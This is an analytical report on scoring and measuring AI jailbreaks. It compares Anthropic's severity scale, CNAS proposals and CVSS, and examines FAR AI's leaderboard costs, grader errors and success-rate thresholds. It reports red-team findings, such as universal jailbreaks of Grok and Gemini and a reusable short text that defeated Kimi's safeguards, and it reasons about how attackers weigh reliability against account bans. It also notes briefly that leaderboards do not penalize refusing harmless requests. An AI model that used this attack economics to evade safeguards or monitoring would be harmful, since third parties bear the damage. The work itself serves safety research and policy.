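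Most of CNAS's axes overlap with Anthropic's scale. Universality resembles breadth, unlocks resembles capability gain, and diffusion covers much of discoverability and ease of weaponization. Depth has no direct counterpart, and it would have been useful for describing Fable 5. It directly describes a jailbreak like UK AISI's, which was more reliable for single questions than for long tasks. Assessors using Anthropic's scale would have to fit that difference into capability gain or ease of weaponization.

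CNAS gives no numbers or formula, so a severe result on one axis isn't hidden in a total score. But two officials could read the same four descriptions and disagree about how serious a jailbreak is, with no rule to settle it.

CNAS's more useful proposal is for CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to run a standing process that reproduces each newly reported jailbreak and variants of it, and tries them on models from across the industry. The agencies would then assess the severity, share the findings within the government and authorize disclosure. Testing variants would show whether a technique works beyond the reported example, and testing other models would show how much it adds to existing tools. Both questions were in dispute in June, and outsiders had to rely mainly on Anthropic's account.

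A government process would have its own conflicts of interest. The NSA was pressing for export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5, so it would hardly have been a neutral judge of the Amazon report. Reproducing a jailbreak helps most if the government publishes enough of the result for others to challenge it or lets an independent tester repeat the work.

Neither proposal specifies how severe a jailbreak must be before a model is taken offline. CNAS says that higher risk calls for a stronger and faster response, ranging from a patch to cutting off public access. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one being used to devastate power grids or banking systems. With an agreed score, officials and Anthropic would have known what they were arguing about in June, but they would still have had to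 argue about the response.

### What happened with scores for software flaws

Anthropic modeled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the problems that arose when organizations used CVSS scores to decide what to fix. A CVSS base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the vulnerable system is exposed to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that fixing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random. The US government used the scores to set repair deadlines for years, then switched to a decision procedure that considers such factors.

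The CJS scale also has no axis that records whether anyone is using a jailbreak, even though Anthropic's example of a most severe jailbreak is one that attackers are already using. For software, a separate system uses data about past attacks to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. Nobody could build an equally good system for jailbreaks yet, because developers publish little about which jailbreaks criminals use. Developers could start by publishing each jailbreak's CJS level together with whether their monitoring has found real misuse.

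Resilient Cyber also argues that severity depends on where a company has deployed the model, since a jailbroken customer service chatbot can do much less damage than a jailbroken agent with access to important systems. This is true when an attacker turns someone else's AI agent against its owner. Where the model is deployed matters less for the misuse that Anthropic's scale covers, where attackers use their own accounts to get help with attacks elsewhere.

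### When the developer keeps the score

AI companies already have a lot of control over how people judge jailbreaks. AI Frontiers reports that even FAR AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release, finds that companies contest the severity of its findings and set the timetable for fixes on their own. A published scale could reduce this control, because a company that disputes a finding would have to say which axis it disagrees about. It could also increase it by letting the company present a self-serving judgment as a calculation.

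The rule against lowering a total stops a company from calculating CJS-3 and announcing CJS-2, but it doesn't stop the company from giving a low score on one axis at the start. A zero for capability gain ends the assessment. The capability gain score is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because they would need the jailbreak's output and comparable tests on other models.

In Anthropic's defense, it invited criticism of the draft and worked on it with Amazon, the company whose report had led to Fable 5 being taken offline. Anyone with the evidence can apply the published criteria and announce a different result. Several assessors could also score the same jailbreak independently. If the developer gave it 0 for capability gain and two outside experts gave it 2, readers would know which criterion they disagreed on.

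Resilient Cyber recommends that an industry body own the scale, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP is developing AIVSS, its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The project's founding members include the article's writer and representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Moving the scale to OWASP would give other organizations a say in the rules, but someone independent would still have to score each jailbreak.

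### When the baseline is a rival's model

Anthropic measures capability gain against what attackers can already get, including from other companies' models. The severity of a jailbreak therefore depends partly on how careful those companies are. If a rival released an unguarded model as capable as Fable 5, the severity score of every Fable 5 jailbreak would drop toward CJS-0, even though Anthropic's safeguards had not improved.

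Under CVSS, by contrast, a flaw in one company's server software is just as severe when a competitor's software has a similar one, because the people at risk are those who run the first company's software. The victims of an AI-assisted attack are usually third parties, and it makes no difference to them which model the attacker used. So a jailbreak adds little harm if attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. This is a good defense of Anthropic's baseline when the alternative is an ordinary scanner or a model that people can download and run without safeguards.

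The defense that other models offer the same help is weaker when those models also have safeguards. Suppose three companies' models can all write a certain exploit, and one jailbreak works on all three. Each company can say that its model adds nothing, because attackers could jailbreak one of the other two. All three would rate the jailbreak CJS-0, and none would have a reason to fix it quickly, even though attackers would lose the capability if all three did. Anthropic's description of the baseline doesn't specify whether a rival model counts if attackers would have to jailbreak it too. Assessors could avoid the problem by counting only the help that other models give without a jailbreak.

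0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a competing score, treats such cases in the opposite way. It rates jailbreak techniques from 0 to 10, based on how many models and vendors they affect, how many subjects they work on and how dangerous the answers are, so a technique scores higher if it works on every company's model. Such a technique could reasonably get a high score from 0DIN and a low one from Anthropic, because 0DIN's score is the better guide to how much work the industry has to do and Anthropic's is the better guide to how much harm one company's failure adds.

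### Who uses the scale

The companies that helped draft the CJS scale haven't necessarily agreed to use it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar, CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy. These closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. Frontier Model Forum's *the ai security landscape* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as its members, so a broader group of companies is behind the November proposal than the four that Anthropic named in June. The resemblance suggests that the Forum built on Anthropic's draft, but it could also have borrowed from CVSS independently.

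There seems to be no public CJS rating of a real jailbreak apart from Anthropic's own illustrations. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" of Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the name of the top CJS level, but outsiders can check the statement only if they know how Anthropic scored the jailbreaks it did find. Scores for the four sessions in which Trajectory Labs got a working exploit would be a good start. Anthropic says a less capable model supplied the critical steps, which implies a capability gain at or near zero.

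## Success-rate thresholds and the cost of a reliable jailbreak

On Anthropic's severity scale, a jailbreak scores high for ease of weaponization if it works on the first or second try. FAR AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, requires jailbreaks to be reliable. It counts a jailbreak as universal only if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field of misuse, and it measures a model's safeguards by what an attacker would have to spend to find such a jailbreak.

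### Four models under the same attacks

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They combined 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. They drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. They tried the candidates on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, with harmful requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

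Each field had 72 requests. To save money, the researchers first tried each candidate jailbreak on eight requests per field, then on another 24, and dropped it if it succeeded on fewer than half. They tested only the remaining candidates on all 72. This screening should have eliminated few good jailbreaks, since one with a true success rate of 75% would pass the first round 97% of the time.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average spent per jailbreak found at random |
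|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's candidate jailbreaks worked 77% of the time on Grok and 46% on Gemini, so someone with that much experience would usually need to try only one or two.

The researchers didn't tune their candidates to the requests, so their results are better evidence of breadth than Anthropic's contests. But the 75% threshold is looser than the contests' rule that a jailbreak must work on every question. A method that works on 75% of requests would succeed on ten out of ten only 6% of the time, with one try at each.

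Timm and colleagues also estimate how much an attacker would spend in each field if the attacker tested random candidates until one proved to be a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
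| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

FAR AI's headline that Grok and Gemini each broke for under $300 is based on the averages in the first table. By the second measure, breaking Gemini cost more than $300 in every field. The measure also changes which of Grok's fields looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a figure of $24 for cyber, which is the most expensive of the four fields in which Grok broke in the second table. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working "across every domain we tested", but neither the random search nor the expert found a universal biological jailbreak of Grok 4.5.

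The biology results may make all four models look safer than they are. FAR AI's staff checked 600 of the automatic grader's verdicts and found that it had missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If the grader missed a third of the successes of a method that worked every time, that method would score 67% and fail the test. The grader can't miss that many for every method, because ten biological jailbreaks passed the test on the older Grok 4.3. Grading errors are less likely to explain the zeros in the Claude and GPT rows, because the staff ultimately found no missed jailbreaks in 200 answers from the older models Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

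### The price of a jailbreak nobody found

In Appendix B of their paper, Timm and colleagues calculate the cost as, in simplified notation,

C = c × n × (N / W) × D.

Here c is the average price of one try, n is the average number of tries spent on each candidate, and N is the number of candidates. W is roughly the number of candidates that would pass both a short screening test and a longer confirmation test. If ten of 1,000 candidates would pass, the attacker tests about 100 to find one. D raises the cost when the successful candidates are near-copies. That correction is hard to justify for an attacker who picks at random, because ten similar jailbreaks are as easy to find as ten different ones. It matters more to the developer, who may be able to block all ten with one fix.

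When no candidate works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then set W to about 3, because a thousand failures rule out a success rate above about three in 1,000 at the 95% level, just as a thousand hours without a jailbreak did for Fable 5's bug bounty. An attacker would therefore have to try at least 333 candidates on average. They estimate that this would cost $14,200.

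This is a lower bound on the average cost to an attacker, though they describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If exactly three in 1,000 candidates worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one in the first hundred, which would cost about $4,300.

The bound also depends on how many candidates the testers tried. If they had tried 10,000 without success, the bound would have been ten times as high for the same model. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same bound because the testers ran the same test on both, so one could still be far harder to break than the other.

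The $14,200 figure doesn't seem to follow from the printed formula. An attacker who screens candidates gives up on a hopeless one after eight tries, while one who doesn't screen makes 103. The bound should therefore be about 13 times lower with screening, but Timm and colleagues give $14,200 in both cases. If $14,200 is right without screening, the bound with screening is about $1,100. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still rank above Gemini, but the gap between them and Grok in chemistry would be at least elevenfold, not "over a hundredfold".

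If the next random candidate worked on Fable 5, the best estimate would be one success in 1,001 candidates, or about $43,000 per jailbreak, and the lower bound would fall from $14,200 to about $9,000. The success would rule out the possibility that no candidate ever works, and it would provide a very uncertain estimate where there had been only a bound. Comparing the new "$43,000" with the earlier "over $14,200" could therefore wrongly suggest that the model had become harder to break.

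A jailbreak found in some other way would not change the bound, because the bound covers only random picks from FAR AI's pool. The pool excludes methods that adapt to the model's replies, which Timm and colleagues expect to work better against well-defended models. UK AISI's testers, who had inside information, often needed only hours to find a universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.6. At $300 an hour, eight hours of expert time would cost $2,400. FAR AI's own staff got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards in 2025, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, and OpenAI fixed the weakness before release. The figure of over $14,200 is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would pay.

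### Newer models and other rankings

At least one other ranking matched FAR AI's order. *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), the August edition of the security company F5's index, put Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. But these rankings go out of date quickly. In a later version of the index, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 is third, four places above Fable 5.1, so FAR AI's July result is weak evidence about the Grok models people use now.

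FAR AI tested another model in November. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) reports that the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests. Adding the same short text to every request raised this to as much as 99.4%. That is well above the 75% threshold, and because the text never changed, anyone could reuse it without skill.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models and instead measures the chance that an attack succeeds in one attempt. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical misuse. These figures can't be compared with FAR AI's counts, because a 6% average could mean that every attack works 6% of the time, or that one attack in 16 always works and the rest never do. The model would have a universal jailbreak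 by FAR AI's rule only in the second case.

FAR AI's leaderboard also doesn't penalize refusing harmless requests, so a model that refused every chemistry question would score very well in chemistry. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tests both whether refusals hold under common attacks and whether the model still answers harmless requests.

### What a 75% success rate is worth

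A high threshold is meant to separate a lucky answer from what Davies calls a "recipe" for consistently getting harmful, accurate information. Whether 75% is the right threshold depends on the attacker.

Suppose each try costs $0.10 and an attacker needs 20 good answers.

| | Method that works 75% of the time | Method that works 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of one good answer | $0.13 | $2.00 |
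| Tries for 20 good answers, if the attacker can recognize them | 27 | 400 |
| Total cost | $2.67 | $40 |
| Chance that 20 answers are all good, with one try each | 0.3% | Practically zero |

For attackers who can recognize a good answer, the better method saves about $37. That is less than the cheapest search in FAR AI's second table, so they would do better to use the first 5% method they find. FAR AI's figures would then overstate their costs. The figures also include the cost of confirming that a method is reliable, and an attacker with only 20 questions may not need that confirmation. In Timm and colleagues' sensitivity analysis, the estimated cost even falls as the threshold rises, partly because a higher success rate takes fewer tries to confirm.

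Attackers who can't recognize a good answer need a more reliable method. If they asked 20 questions once each with a method that works 75% of the time, they would almost certainly get some bad answers. For an even chance that all 20 answers are good, the method would have to work 97% of the time. At the 99.4% reported for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the chance is 89%.

The 75% threshold is therefore too strict for one kind of attacker and too lenient for the other. Most real attackers are probably somewhere in between, since anyone can recognize a refusal but only an expert may notice a wrong quantity in a confident answer. It matters a lot how often a jailbroken model gives such wrong answers, and FAR AI didn't check the answers for accuracy. Jailbreaks made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate in Anthropic's tests, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of accuracy disappears as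 models become more capable.

The example also assumes that a method fails at random. FAR AI's 75% is the share of requests that succeeded with one try each. If the same quarter of requests fails every time, an attacker who needs 20 answers gets about 15 and never the rest, however many times they try. Repeating the failed requests would show whether the failures are random and would add little to the cost of the test.

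A low success rate increases an attacker's risk of detection more than it increases their expenses. If every failure is a blocked request and the developer bans an account after 20 of them, a 5% method yields about one good answer per account, so an attacker who wants 20 answers needs about 19 accounts. A 75% method fails only about seven times while producing 20 answers, so one account is usually enough. A high success rate is therefore most valuable against a developer that monitors its users closely. Without monitoring, a 5% method is nearly as good for anyone who can recognize a useful answer.

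### How graders and repeated tries change the rate

A success rate also depends on who decides what counts as success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, to Llama 2-7B, a small, older open model. They used no jailbreak and left the model's randomness at a common default setting. They counted a request as broken if any of its 100 answers was judged a success.

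The lenient test counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. This gave a success rate of 100%, although some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. The rate was 50% with a stricter grader, a language model that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was, and about 42% in an informal manual review.

Even the lower figures confirm Angell and colleagues' finding that a single refusal doesn't mean a model will always refuse. But grading errors also add up over repeated tries. A grader that mislabeled 0.7% of harmless answers as harmful would count half of the requests as jailbroken even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

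Grading errors are a good reason to set a high threshold. FAR AI's grader wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attempts that its staff checked. At that rate, 72 requests with one try each would produce about two false successes, and a candidate needs 54 successes to count as a universal jailbreak under FAR AI's rule. Grading errors could therefore cause many false alarms in a table of "at least one success in 100 tries", but they could hardly create a universal jailbreak. But a high threshold also means that successes the grader misses can keep a real universal jailbreak from qualifying, as may have happened in biology.

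Changing the grader can also reverse how attacks rank. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models. One attack ranked first, with a 96% success rate, when they checked answers for refusal phrases, but last, with 2.7%, under the stricter grader. On one of the models, 31 of that attack's 50 final answers only restated the request in English. Another attack scored 0% with a third grader and 37% with the stricter grader, so the graders differ in more than strictness.

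The number of tries matters just as much. One attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher than another's under the original settings, but 50 points lower after the researchers changed how many answers each attack could collect and how it searched for them. The models were small and had no separate classifiers, so the exact rates are weak evidence about Fable 5, but the measurement problems would affect tests of any model.

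Conversation length has a similar effect. Cisco's *Proprietary problems* compares 15 models under single-message and multi-message attacks. Single-message attacks succeeded about equally often against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.2%) and GPT-5.4 (2.7%). Over several messages, the rates were 11.2% and 24.7%. Three Amazon models resisted attacks better in the longer conversations. FAR AI used single messages, sometimes with prewritten follow-ups, so its ranking might change if the attacker could respond to what the model wrote.

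### One attack with many settings

Most attacks have settings that the attacker can change, and researchers often publish only the success rate for the best setting they tried. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that defenders also need to know how well the attack usually works and how many requests it can get past the safeguards when the attacker tries every setting.

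They tested one attack with two settings of six values each, and ran all 36 combinations on the same 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Best combination | Average of all 36 | Requests that at least one combination broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 3% | 43% |

The best result for Mistral-7B makes the attack look five times as effective as it usually is, but the best combination failed on 19 requests where other combinations succeeded. A developer that blocked only that combination would leave much of the weakness in place.

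Part of the increase from 81% to 100% comes from having 36 tries at each request instead of one. If the best combination failed at random, a second try would raise its success rate to 96%. Running that combination 36 times on each request would show how much the other combinations add.

If 20 candidates each worked on a different 5% of requests, together they would break every request, but none would come near the 75% threshold, and FAR AI's leaderboard would show zero universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues tried all 1,500 candidates on the same 40 requests, so they could report how many of those requests at least one candidate broke. A high share for Fable 5 would raise concern about expert attackers, who can try many candidates and keep the good answers. It would matter less for novices, who may not be able to tell which of the 1,500 answers to trust.

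### When a critic should have to show a high rate

One verified answer refutes a claim that a model never gives that kind of answer, however low the jailbreak's success rate. A low rate can also be enough to show that safeguards won't stop an expert. If an expert needs one answer to get past a bottleneck and can recognize it, a method that works 5% of the time provides it for about $2. A developer that dismissed the method as unreliable would be responding to a claim about novices. To rebut the claim about experts, it would have to show that its monitoring would catch the expert during the 19 or so failures expected before the first success, or that the answer doesn't help.

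A critic who says that a novice could use the model to complete a long project should need stronger evidence, namely a method that keeps working on requests the critic didn't choose and experts who confirm that the answers are right. A 75% success rate with no check on accuracy is too weak for this, as the 0.3% in the example shows, but it is more than enough to show that a developer has neglected known attacks. FAR AI's accompanying Minimal Standard for Safeguards is meant to identify such neglect. To meet it, developers only have to withstand common attacks with defenses that their competitors already use. FAR AI says that a model that fails the standard certainly lacks state-of-the-art protection, though one that meets it may still be insecure.

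To dispute a developer's claimed jailbreak success rate, a critic needs to measure the rate in the same way as the developer and make enough tries. Suppose the developer claims 1%. One success in 20 tries is a rate of 5%, but if the claim were true, 20 tries would still produce at least one success 18% of the time. Five successes in 100 tries is also 5%, but 100 tries would produce at least five successes only 0.3% of the time.

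Developers and testers who use a threshold should publish the highest success rate any method reached, as well as the number of methods that passed. Under FAR AI's rule, a model whose most effective jailbreak works on 70% of requests and a model whose most effective jailbreak works on 2% can both be reported as having no universal jailbreak. The 70% method would pass by chance about one time in five, so a small change in the list of requests could change the reported result from no universal jailbreaks to one.
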